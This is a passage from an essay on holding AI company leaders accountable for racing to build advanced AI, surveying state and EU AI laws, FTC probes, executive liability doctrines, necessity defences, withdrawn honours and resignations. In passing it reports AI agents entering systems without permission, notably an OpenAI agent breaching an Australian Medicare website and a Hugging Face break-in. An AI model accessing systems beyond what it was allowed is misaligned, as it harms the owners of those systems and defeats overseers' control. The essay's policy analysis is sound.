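| New York RAISE Act | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
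| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | The provider of the model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 |

SB 53's fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a company is liable if it fails to publish a required document, misleads people about catastrophic risk, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own published safety framework. A good-faith statement that was reasonable in the circumstances does not count as misleading. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

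New York and Illinois followed this model closely. Under the texts published by the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly, each state's attorney general enforces the main penalties and private citizens have no right to sue. Illinois pays what it collects into a fund run by the attorney general, so none of it is set aside for people the company harmed. Illinois also requires companies to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) dates that requirement to January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect.

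SB 813, signed in September 2026, is weaker than it is sometimes taken to be. Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, welcomed the signing as a "landmark" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law creates a system for approving independent organisations to check AI models, but the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require any developer to use one. If someone later sues over harm, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case, so the law is more likely to help an executive's defence than to lead to a penalty.

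None of these laws makes executives liable for their company's violations. SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as "a person who has trained" a model of the required size, and in law "person" can mean a company or a human being. The European definition of a provider also includes natural persons. Both definitions would cover an individual who built a model in his own name, but hardly anyone builds models at this scale that way. New York requires privately held developers to list everyone who owns five per cent or more, so a founder's name may well appear in the state's files, but only as an owner.

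The American penalties also don't target racing itself. A company is liable for breaking its own safety framework, but it writes the framework and can rewrite it. SB 53 requires it to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it published the new policy and its reasons. A company that does this has not broken its framework, because SB 53 enforces only the commitments in force at the time. A company also wouldn't be liable merely for releasing a model that fell short of the standards it recommends to the whole industry, if its framework never committed it to them.

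Legislators chose to keep the fines small. SB 53's maximum of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the fines can reach. An analysis by the California Assembly records that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York reduced its penalties from $10 million and $30 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the law with SB 1047, a predecessor that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have allowed fines of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the first fine could have reached $100 million.

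The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. Their support is some evidence that they accept outside rules, and the audit requirement is a real burden. But both companies could easily afford the bill's penalties, so supporting it is a very mild way of accepting punishment.

The European law is more serious. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, and the European Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, according to its *Article 101* page. A company that skipped this work to keep up with a rival might therefore be fined for something close to careless racing. With $20 billion in turnover, it could owe up to $600 million. The company would still pay the fine, so the cost would fall mostly on its shareholders.

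### The probes and the accord

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 15 October that the FTC had sent OpenAI and Anthropic legally binding demands for documents, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency had confirmed this. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested in September that developers should be liable if agents they instruct in security tests go on to hack someone. The FTC also reportedly plans to seek testimony from the companies' top executives, according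 to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

The FTC can act against individual executives. After hackers stole data on about 2.5 million customers of Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, the agency brought a case against the chief executive as well as the company. Its final order, in 2023, requires him to set up a security programme at any business he later runs that collects data on enough people. A similar order could still apply to an AI executive who moved to another laboratory. But the FTC usually can't fine anyone for a first unfair or deceptive practice, and its complaint would be that a company misled or endangered consumers, which is narrower than the complaint against racing.

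Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same week under consumer protection laws. The case concerns the safety and mental health of young people who use ChatGPT, so it has little to do with the race.

In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A Senate inquiry can lead to a subpoena, and a witness who lies to it commits a crime, but senators can't convict or fine an executive for what he did at work. They can make him explain himself to elected officials, in public and under oath. This provides some of what Walzer wanted from publicity, though no penalty follows.

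The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has less force than either investigation. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that the accord is voluntary and that Trump called it "morally binding". No one can sue a company for breaking it. It could still matter indirectly. The FTC has long treated a broken public promise, such as a false privacy policy, as a deceptive practice, and SB 53 penalises false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that claimed to follow the accord and secretly did not might therefore be liable for the claim, though a company that openly abandoned the accord probably would not be liable.

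### Making one person answer for a company

American food and drug law has the oldest well-developed method of holding executives personally responsible. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that repackaged other firms' drugs, and some of its shipments were adulterated or had misleading labels. A jury convicted him although it could not agree about the company. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four, without requiring proof that he knew about the shipments. The majority reasoned that Congress preferred to put the hardship on people who could at least find out about a danger rather than on a public that could do nothing about it. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and should not be lightly assigned to someone with no evil intention.

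*United States v. Park* (1975) clarified the rule. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, when inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse. He said he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates. The Court held that the government need only show that an executive had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. The executive could defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. Park was fined $250 in all, but later sentences have been heavier. After a salmonella outbreak in 2010, the egg producers Austin and Peter DeCoster pleaded guilty under the same doctrine and were each sentenced to three months in jail.

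Levy thinks people who could not have avoided blame don't deserve punishment, and the responsible corporate officer doctrine protects some of them by allowing a defence of powerlessness. AI executives often sound powerless when they describe the race. But an executive who can't stop his rivals can still stop his own company from releasing a model, and the doctrine would hold him responsible only for his own company's conduct. He would have to plead necessity instead, arguing that stopping would have made things worse.

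The doctrine can't be applied directly to AI. It works because Congress made shipping adulterated food a crime regardless of intent. The American AI statutes impose civil penalties on companies, so there is no underlying crime for which an executive could share responsibility.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to sign certifications of their financial reports. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine. The signature prevents him from later claiming that he never read the report, but proving what he knew is still hard. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the act, was acquitted in 2005.

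An early version of California's SB 1047 would have made a senior officer of an AI company certify compliance with the bill's safety rules under penalty of perjury. Critics said this could send start-up founders to prison, supporters replied that perjury covers only deliberate lies, and legislators removed the clause in August 2024. Certification suits safety less well than accounting, because accountants have agreed methods for checking a balance sheet and nobody has an equally reliable way to check that a model will not cause a catastrophe. An executive could honestly certify that his company had run the required tests. But if he had to certify that the model was safe, he would either refuse or sign a statement he could not know to be true.

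Britain's regime for senior managers in finance, introduced for banks in 2016, sets out in writing, in advance, what each manager is responsible for. Regulators can penalise a manager if the firm breaks a rule in his area and they show that he did not take the steps a person in his position could reasonably have taken. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. A separate British offence, reckless mismanagement that causes a bank to fail, carries up to seven years in prison, though prosecutors do not appear to have used it.

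The British approach may fit an AI company best. It does not require a court to decide whether racing was right on the whole, and it prevents executives from blaming each other afterwards. Its weakness is that "reasonable steps" depends on what careful people in the trade normally do, so if every company is racing, a racing executive may look reasonable.

### Bills that would reach executives

Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 would go further than any law in force. In October, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill would apply the federal hacking statute to anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or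 had reason to know, that an agent could hack.

The bill's sponsors describe its target differently. Hawley talks mainly about companies being "on the hook", while Murphy says the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time". A criminal law that applies to developers doesn't automatically send chief executives to prison. Unless the bill adds a rule like the one in *Park*, prosecutors would probably need to show that the executive personally took part in the failure. Even so, the bill would cover something close to the July break-in.

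Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit AI that far surpasses people and temporarily halt work on certain advanced models. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that it would also set up a cabinet department to police the industry. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, certain company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could forfeit assets and lose their authorisation to operate.

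This bill would create the offence that the comparison with civil disobedience lacks. An executive who believed that the ban would let a worse actor win could break it openly, say why, and accept the sentence. Walzer's argument would then apply to him much as it applies to a politician who orders torture.

The best argument for personal liability is that a fine on a company falls on shareholders, many of whom had no say, while the person who made the decision keeps his job and his shares. Executives also know more than outsiders. SB 53 gives employees who assess catastrophic risks a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company. The company must pass those reports to its officers and directors at least every quarter, so an executive will find it difficult to deny afterwards that he had heard about the dangers.

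There are also serious arguments against punishing executives personally. Prosecutors judge a decision after they know how it turned out, and a catastrophe would make almost any earlier choice look reckless. People who expect prosecution may stop writing down their doubts, which would be a loss in an industry where outsiders depend on insiders' warnings. Careful people might avoid the top jobs and leave them to people who worry less. Trump and others also object that new restrictions would slow American development, but that objection is about rules in general and has less force against a rule that punishes only recklessness.

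According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's own draft federal bill would have independent evaluators report models that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, and would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to halt their release. Stopping a dangerous model is probably more useful than punishing someone after it has done damage. But the bill leaves open what should happen to a leader who released such a model before anyone intervened.

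### Pleading necessity in court

People charged with a crime can sometimes plead necessity, the defence that failed for Dudley and Stephens in England. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American state laws, allows it when a person believes that breaking the law is necessary to avoid a greater harm than the one the law aims to prevent. New York requires an emergency, an injury that is about to happen, and a situation "occasioned or developed through no fault of the actor".

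An AI executive would have trouble with every part of New York's test. He fears that a rival will build dangerous AI first, perhaps in a few years, but courts normally expect the harm to be minutes or hours away. He also has lawful alternatives, such as asking the government to restrain everyone. If a legislature had heard the argument about China and banned the race anyway, a court would be very reluctant to accept that argument as an excuse for ignoring the ban. New York's law expressly rules out a defence that rests only on the view that the statute is unwise.

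The requirement of no fault may be the hardest to meet. A prosecutor would quote Amodei's remark that being ahead speeds up the field. The Model Penal Code is more lenient, since someone who recklessly created the emergency loses the defence only if recklessness is enough to commit the offence. The superintelligence bill punishes reckless violations, so a court that applied the Code's rule would deny the defence to a founder who had recklessly helped to start the race. Federal courts are not bound by the Code, and in 2001 the Supreme Court called it an open question whether they can recognise a necessity defence that Congress has not written into a statute.

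The Supreme Court of Canada stated the point about fault more precisely in *Perka v. The Queen* (1984). Smugglers taking cannabis from Colombia to a meeting point off Alaska ran into engine trouble and bad weather, and landed on the Canadian coast. The court held that their smuggling did not by itself defeat the plea of necessity. But if a person could foresee that his conduct would probably lead to an emergency in which he would have to break the law, the situation is hardly an emergency. An executive who announced years ago that a race would be dangerous, then joined it, fits this description fairly well. He can answer that the race would have happened without him, and the court's test does not settle how much weight that should carry.

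In *Perka*, the court also treated necessity as an excuse and not a justification, the distinction Walzer took from Austin. It refused to say that the smugglers' act was right, and said only that the law should not punish someone who had no realistic choice. Walzer would agree that the act remains wrong, but a successful plea still ends in an acquittal, without the punishment he demands.

Civil law accounts better for the moral remainder. In 1905 a ship's crew in Duluth, Minnesota, kept their vessel tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the waves drove it against the dock, which was damaged. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), the state's supreme court agreed that the crew had acted prudently, since leaving would have been reckless. It still made the ship's owner pay $500 for the damage, because the owner had saved the ship at the expense of someone else's property. An AI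 company could owe compensation on the same principle even if its necessity claim were true. Such compensation is reparation, and Eggert's defence of the victim's rights supports a similar conclusion.

### Who actually pays

Even when the law holds an executive liable, someone else often pays. Delaware law lets a company cover its executives' legal costs, settlements and fines if they acted in good faith and reasonably believed their conduct was in the company's interests, or at least not opposed to them. In a criminal case, they must also have had no reasonable cause to think their conduct was unlawful. So a leader who raced because he thought it was right is more likely to qualify for reimbursement than a dishonest one.

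Companies also buy insurance for directors and officers, which can cover some losses that the company is not allowed to cover. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, shareholders sued the company's directors for ignoring safety. The case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid. Policies normally exclude fraud and deliberate crime, but usually only after a final court ruling has established them. Until then the insurer pays for the defence, and a settlement may avoid the exclusion.

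Some regulators have blocked these routes. The British financial regulator forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their staff, or to insure against them. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's settlements commonly bar defendants from having a company or insurer reimburse a penalty. In 2018 Elon Musk paid $20 million, roughly a thousandth of his fortune at the time, to settle the commission's claim that he had misled investors by announcing he had funding to take Tesla private. Tesla paid another $20 million. Musk neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

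An AI leader who meant to accept punishment would therefore have to give up protections that lawyers routinely secure for their clients. He would decline reimbursement and insurance for any penalty, and the company would have to agree not to raise his pay to make up for it. He would admit the facts publicly instead of settling without an admission. He would not plead necessity to escape conviction, though he could explain his reasons to the judge who sentenced him, as Daschner did. He could still keep his lawyer and contest a false charge. Civil disobedients often have good lawyers, and accepting punishment for a wrong doesn't mean accepting it for something one didn't do.

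### The law against the five conditions

The state AI laws meet some of the conditions drawn from Walzer's essay. An attorney general brings the case, a court sets the amount, and the matter closes once the company has paid. The penalty is also for a specific violation, though a fine for a late incident report punishes only the lateness. But the company has a large say in what counts as an offence, because it drafts the framework that it can later be fined for breaking.

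A lawsuit is public, but California, New York and Illinois all exempt reports of critical safety incidents from their public records laws, and publish only anonymous, combined information about them. They have good reason to, since a detailed account of how a model escaped its controls might help someone repeat it. But if the attorney general doesn't sue, citizens may never learn which company was responsible for an incident.

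The penalties in American AI statutes are far too light to make a leader hesitate, and none of them falls on the leader personally. Article 101 could hurt a company badly, and an executive with a large shareholding would lose some money along with the other shareholders, but that loss wouldn't condemn him for anything he did.

The superintelligence bill could meet all five conditions. It would create a definite crime, for which a court could publicly convict a named person and set a finite sentence. The maximum of twenty years would be a terrible penalty for a leader who turned out to be right, but a judge could give a shorter sentence if the motive was honest. The bill was still in committee in the autumn of 2026. Even if Congress passed it, it would not apply to racing that had already taken place.

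## Would losing office or public honour count as punishment?

No legislature had made racing a crime by the autumn of 2026, so any penalty for it must come from outside the criminal courts. Denying power and glory to the worst offenders, as Walzer suggested at the end of his 1973 essay, needs no statute. He thought power and glory were the greatest rewards people can win from one another. A company head's power comes mainly with the office, and glory means titles, prizes, invitations and a good name.

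These penalties partly meet the objection that a leader who had no better choice does not deserve to suffer. Nobody has a right to a knighthood, and few people have a right to keep running a company. If we withhold these things from a leader who turns out to be blameless, he may be bitterly disappointed, but we do him far less injustice than if we had sent him to prison.

It is harder to show that such a loss is a punishment. Most people never receive a knighthood, and every executive eventually leaves office, without anyone condemning them. Withholding an honour expresses condemnation only if the person would otherwise have received it and other people understand why he did not. Similarly, leaving office is a penalty only if the leader leaves because of the wrong he did.

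Walzer also made an exception for "those lucky few whose extraordinary achievements make us forget the lies they told". He seems to be describing how people behave rather than approving of it, but the exception could easily cover AI leaders, who expect their systems to cure diseases and make the world much richer. If they are right, a grateful public will probably forget how they behaved in the race to build those systems. If they are badly wrong, there may be no honour left to deny them. A public that wanted to withhold honour would therefore have to do so before it knew the outcome.

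### The commander without a peerage

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer discusses Arthur Harris, who led the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command from February 1942 until the end of the war. His crews attacked the centres of German cities at night and killed a large share of the several hundred thousand German civilians who died in Allied bombing. More than 55,000 of the crews also died. After the war, other well-known British commanders received peerages, but Harris did not. By Walzer's account, Harris waited a while for his reward and then left resentfully for southern Africa. Westminster Abbey had a plaque naming Fighter Command's dead pilots but none for the bomber crews. Walzer thinks that in these circumstances the refusal to honour Harris dishonoured him, and that Harris took it that way.

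Walzer gives a qualified defence of the refusal to honour Harris. He would have preferred Churchill to tell the country about the wrong done to secure its survival, and to praise the bomber crews' courage while insisting that nobody could take pride in what they had done. Because Churchill never admitted that the bombing was wrong, Walzer argues, the refusal at least went a small way towards restoring the rules of war. He also finds it cruel, because a desperate nation uses people who lack scruples and then disowns them. This is bleaker than his 1973 essay, in which we want the candidate to make the corrupt deal because he has scruples about it.

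Harris thought he was a scapegoat, and the record partly supports him. The Air Ministry ordered the attacks on cities about a week before he took up his post. Charles Portal, the chief of the air staff, wrote a note to make clear that crews were to aim at built-up areas, not docks or factories. Portal received a barony in 1945 and a viscountcy in 1946. In March 1945, after the destruction of Dresden, Churchill wrote a minute describing some of the raids as terror under other pretexts, then withdrew it when the air staff protested. Churchill became a Knight of the Garter in 1953. Walzer agrees that Churchill deserved a full share of any blame, but he is not much troubled that Churchill escaped it, since later critics can put that right. This seems too relaxed, because if a subordinate is punished while his superiors receive honours, future leaders will learn that they can pass the blame to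 subordinates.

Harris did more than obey, however. When Portal pressed him in the winter of 1944 to concentrate on Germany's oil plants, Harris argued stubbornly for bombing cities and offered to resign. Portal kept him on. The dates also make Harris a poor example of a leader with dirty hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the end of Walzer's supreme emergency to about the close of 1941. On that reading, Harris's whole campaign came too late to be necessary, and the snub was a weak response to something that was simply wrong.

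The worst defect of Harris's dishonour as a punishment was that nobody announced that he had gone without a peerage because of the bombing. Accounts differ on whether ministers withheld one or he refused it because his men had no campaign medal of their own. The dishonour also ended without anyone deciding that it should. Churchill, back in office, gave him a baronetcy in 1953. The Queen Mother unveiled a statue of him in London in 1992 while protesters jeered, and the Queen opened a memorial to the crews in 2012. A citizen could not have learned from any of this what Harris had done wrong or when his punishment was complete.

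### Taking a title back

Britain has treated a company executive more openly. Fred Goodwin was knighted in 2004 for services to banking while he ran the Royal Bank of Scotland, which the government had to rescue in 2008. In January 2012 the Queen cancelled his knighthood on the recommendation of a committee of officials that advises on withdrawing honours. The Cabinet Office said the decision reflected the scale and severity of the harm his actions as chief executive had done. Goodwin had committed no crime, and the committee normally acts against people who have been imprisoned or expelled from a professional body.

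This penalty meets Walzer's requirements much better than the treatment of Harris did. An authority other than Goodwin imposed it in public, for a failure that it described, although "his actions as chief executive" covers several years and many decisions. It did not have to decide whether he deserved prison. But the complaint about scapegoats also applies here. Alistair Darling, the chancellor who had rescued the bank, objected that the government was singling out one man when directors, regulators and other bankers had also made mistakes. Goodwin also kept a pension of more than £340,000 a year, even after agreeing to a large cut. And the withdrawal had no end date. Walzer wants the penalty to end so that the leader's hands can be clean again, and nobody told Goodwin how or when that might happen.

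Britain could also withdraw Demis Hassabis's knighthood, but it would be a mistake to do so merely because his company races. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for using AI to predict the structures of proteins, and Walzer wanted leaders to keep the honour they had earned for the good they did. To deny AI leaders glory in Walzer's sense, people would have to withhold honours that reward them for leading the race. In December 2025 *Time* magazine made "the Architects of AI" its Person of the Year and put Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk on the cover with several others. *Time* has always said that it chooses people for their influence rather than their merit, but the four are unlikely to have seen the cover as a rebuke.

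Nobody is in charge of this kind of honour. If one university decides not to give an executive a degree, another can offer one, and he may never learn about the refusal. Official censure, in which a government publicly condemns a named person for a named act, looks more promising because a government can speak with more authority.

### An apology in Sydney

Australia came close to such a censure in 2026, after an OpenAI agent entered a website of Medicare, the country's public health insurer, without permission. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the agent did this on 18 June and that OpenAI learnt of it in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it e-mailed a publicly available address. *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports Reuters' finding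 that staff checked that inbox once a day. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the incident unacceptable and said he had told Altman of his "extreme concern". His government later described the company's disclosure as inadequate.

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and began with an apology. "Our response here was not good enough," he said. He said the intrusion should not have happened and described new measures, including live monitoring of models during tests. According to Infobae, he claimed the measures had allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours.

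This was a real admission, in public and to elected representatives, about a definite event. But "not good enough" referred to the company's slowness in reporting the breach. Kwon did not apologise for the decision to build such agents quickly, and nobody at the hearing seems to have asked him to. He also said "we" throughout, so listeners could not tell who had waited a month or why. Altman declined to appear. The Straits Times observed that his presence would have attracted more coverage, and that Kwon took no questions from the reporters waiting outside. In Harris's case, the government honoured the superiors and snubbed their subordinate. The Sydney hearing was similar in that a subordinate took the reproaches while his superior stayed away, but Kwon is a senior executive and knew what to expect.

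OpenAI suffered little measurable loss from its apology. In September Albanese said a review would examine whether the company could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). By November federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news aggregator's rewrite of other reports. It adds that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a more direct account, reports that Albanese called the direct implications minor and did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken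 the law.

The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans a regulator with the power to impose large penalties and will consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. These plans may turn out to be the most valuable result of the affair, but they are not a penalty for it, because they would apply only to later conduct and to every developer, Anthropic included. Both companies had told parliament they would welcome a duty to report such breaches, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

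OpenAI probably lost some trust. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same inquiry that his company would have reported a breach within days, and such a remark from a rival may hurt more than one from a minister. But governments were not treating AI leaders as disgraced. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, had met Altman in early September, a week before OpenAI reported the breach. A week before the hearing, the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, had joined President Trump in the White House accord. Altman was still chief executive in November. A reprimand that doesn't affect a leader's office, income or standing with presidents is censure, but it is too light to make him hesitate.

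### A public that benefits

Australia also wants AI companies to invest in research and data centres there. Someone could fairly ask whether a country can condemn companies while seeking their investment. Coady similarly charges that citizens who share a leader's guilt are hypocrites if they shame him. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he pictures them celebrating the happy results of a misdeed while the leader "is shunned or worse".

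The charge applies most strongly to people who demanded the race. An American politician who tells companies that they must beat China, and then denounces an executive for taking risks to do so, is condemning something he asked for. Many other people never demanded the race but may still benefit from it, and Coady's picture of a celebrating public is uncomfortable for them too. But a woman whose cancer an AI system finds early can consistently think its makers were wrong to endanger everybody by hurrying. She honours the good and condemns the wrong, which is the double attitude that Walzer asks of us.

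Hypocrisy is a fault in the person who condemns, and it does not make the condemned person innocent. In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), the philosopher G. A. Cohen separated whether a criticism is true from whether a particular critic is in a position to make it. A driver who speeds may be in no position to criticise another driver for speeding, but the criticism is still true.

The charge does give the public something to do. Customers who say they condemn racing but desert any company that slows down are rewarding what they condemn, and an executive would be right to discount their disapproval. Walzer wrote that those who punish a leader must find a way of paying the price themselves. Here the sacrifice would be fairly modest, perhaps waiting longer for better models or passing over the company that hurried to release one. Governments could make a similar sacrifice by giving up an investment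 or a contract. They could also admit their own part, as Walzer wished Churchill had done.

### Going because something went wrong

Politicians have long resigned to take responsibility. Lord Carrington, Britain's foreign secretary, did so three days after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982, and two other Foreign Office ministers resigned with him. He wrote in his memoirs that the country felt disgraced, that somebody had to purge the disgrace, and that this fell to the minister in charge. Margaret Thatcher refused the resignation of the defence secretary, John Nott, because she needed him for the war.

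The Franks committee, an official inquiry, reported in January 1983 that it would not be justified in blaming the government for Argentina's decision to invade. It also recorded that Carrington had repeatedly asked Nott not to withdraw the navy's patrol ship from the area, a plan that Argentina could read as a loss of interest in the islands. Yet Carrington resigned, while Nott stayed in office. Carrington did not have dirty hands, since he was answering for a failure of judgment that he perhaps had not committed. But his resignation shows how much giving up office can do. Everyone knew why he had resigned, and his departure calmed Parliament at the start of a war. The penalty also ended, since he was secretary general of NATO by 1984.

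In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the American political theorist Dennis Thompson worries that taking responsibility can become a ritual. He argues that when many people contribute to a decision, the leader may accept responsibility for everything without suffering for it, and in a way that discourages further inquiry into who did what. After the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, President Kennedy said that he was the responsible officer of the government, and his approval rating rose above 80 per cent. The director of the CIA had left his post by the end of the year. Thompson's worry also applies to Sydney, where a company accepted responsibility without naming anyone who had failed.

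A resignation is harder to fake than a speech, because the person loses the job. But it can end scrutiny too early, since journalists and legislators often lose interest in the remaining officials once the minister has gone. Thatcher's government avoided this after the Falklands invasion by setting up the Franks inquiry a few months after Carrington resigned. An AI company whose chief executive resigned over a dangerous release would need to hold a similar inquiry and publish its findings about the others who approved the release.

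Resigning in protest is a different act, though the letter may look similar. Cyrus Vance, the American secretary of state, opposed President Carter's plan to rescue the hostages in Tehran in April 1980. He told Carter he would resign whether or not the mission succeeded, kept silent while it was under way, and left after it failed. Vance was condemning a decision others had made. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, did something comparable in September 2026 when he quit before his equity had vested and warned that AI could kill all humans.

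Coxon may have felt he shared some guilt for work he had helped with, in which case leaving was partly a penance. But he wasn't in charge, and nobody was punishing him for the race. It would be perverse to count his loss towards the industry's punishment, because the people who set the pace kept their jobs and shares, while he objected to it and gave his up. Departures like his can still be valuable, because they make it harder for those who remain to say they weren't warned.

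### If the successor is worse

An executive who believes the necessity claim has a reason not to resign. If his company must race because worse people would otherwise win, he must not hand the company to worse people either. Walzer's argument seems to support him. We want the candidate with scruples to make the deal, so we should presumably want the executive with scruples to run the company.

Bernard Williams published a version of this problem in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, hears of a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but an older colleague points out that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no such qualms, who will pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thought a utilitarian would find it obvious that George should take the job. He objected that this leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible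 for what we do, rather than for what others do.

Williams's point supports George's refusal because George wants to keep out of something wrong, but it does little for the executive. An executive who resigned for that reason would be trying to clean his hands by leaving, whereas Walzer's leader accepts that his hands are dirty and submits to a penalty. If resigning is the penalty, the harm it might do to everyone else matters a great deal, since Walzer never suggested that the public should suffer so that a leader can atone.

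The objection therefore has to be answered on the facts, and it combines the claim that this company must stay near the front with the claim that this man must lead it. The worse actor in the necessity claim is a rival company or an authoritarian state, and neither takes over when a chief executive leaves. His board appoints a successor, often someone who has worked with him for years and holds similar views. At Anthropic the board also has to approve changes to the company's safety policy, so a new chief executive could not discard it alone. A leader who says that nobody else in his company can be trusted is admitting another failure, because he hired them and had years to prepare a successor.

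One person can sometimes make a difference. Victor Tadros, a philosopher of law, has defended taking part in a war one knows to be unjust in order to make the fighting more restrained. Coady replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that an ordinary recruit can hardly expect to achieve this, and would face great pressure to commit the wrongs he hoped to prevent. A general could achieve much more, and a chief executive's position is closer to a general's than to a recruit's. But rivals and investors also put pressure on the executive, and after several years at the front of the field he should be able to name occasions when he restrained the company.

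OpenAI's history gives the objection its best support. In November 2023 the company's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. If he had not returned, much of the company might have moved to Microsoft, a larger competitor that the board did not control. The episode also shows how weak a board can be against a popular founder. At Meta, the directors could not remove Mark Zuckerberg against his will because he controls a majority of the votes.

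If leaders who admit wrongdoing lose their jobs and those who deny it stay, the industry will gradually fill up with people who admit nothing, and better succession planning would not solve this. If one company's leader resigns for racing and the others face no similar pressure, the race might get slightly worse. That is a serious reason not to demand immediate resignation from anyone who confesses, and it applies most strongly to companies with independent boards, which may well be the more careful ones.

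### Leaving on a fixed date

A leader might meet part of the objection by delaying his departure. Suppose a company releases a model that falls short of the company's own recommended standard because a careless rival is close behind. On the same day, the chief executive announces that he will leave in eighteen months because of that decision, and the board publishes the date. The company then has time to find a successor and does not lose its leader during the emergency he described.

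Coady's example of a ruler who inherits an unjust war and ends it gradually suggests how the leader should spend those months. Coady thinks the ruler should also change whatever led to the war, for instance by removing belligerent officials and rethinking alliances. Similarly, an executive would press for limits that bind every company and make sure that his successor supported them. Vance's example suggests that the executive should leave even if the release goes well, since Vance was going to leave even if the mission succeeded. An executive who left only if the release went badly would be answering for bad luck, but on Walzer's view he did wrong when he made the decision, whatever happened afterwards.

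The delay has its own risks. A leader with eighteen months left may rush to finish the system he wants to be remembered for, and rivals may exploit his weakened authority. The strongest temptation will be to extend the date, since there will always be another emergency, so the date can't depend on the race being over. The board should set it, and only the board should be able to change it, with published reasons. Unless the reason for the penalty is stated at the outset, the public won't be able to tell it from an ordinary retirement.

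An AI executive who loses his post will also leave rich. Dennis Muilenburg lost his post as chief executive of Boeing in December 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes. He received no severance pay and forfeited share awards worth about $14.6 million, but he left with some $62 million in pension benefits and shares. A founder usually owns far more than a hired manager, and his shares may keep rising in value because his successor continues the AI race. He would lose his job over the wrong but keep the profits from it, unless he gave those up as well. If his shares carry enough votes, he may not lose much power either.

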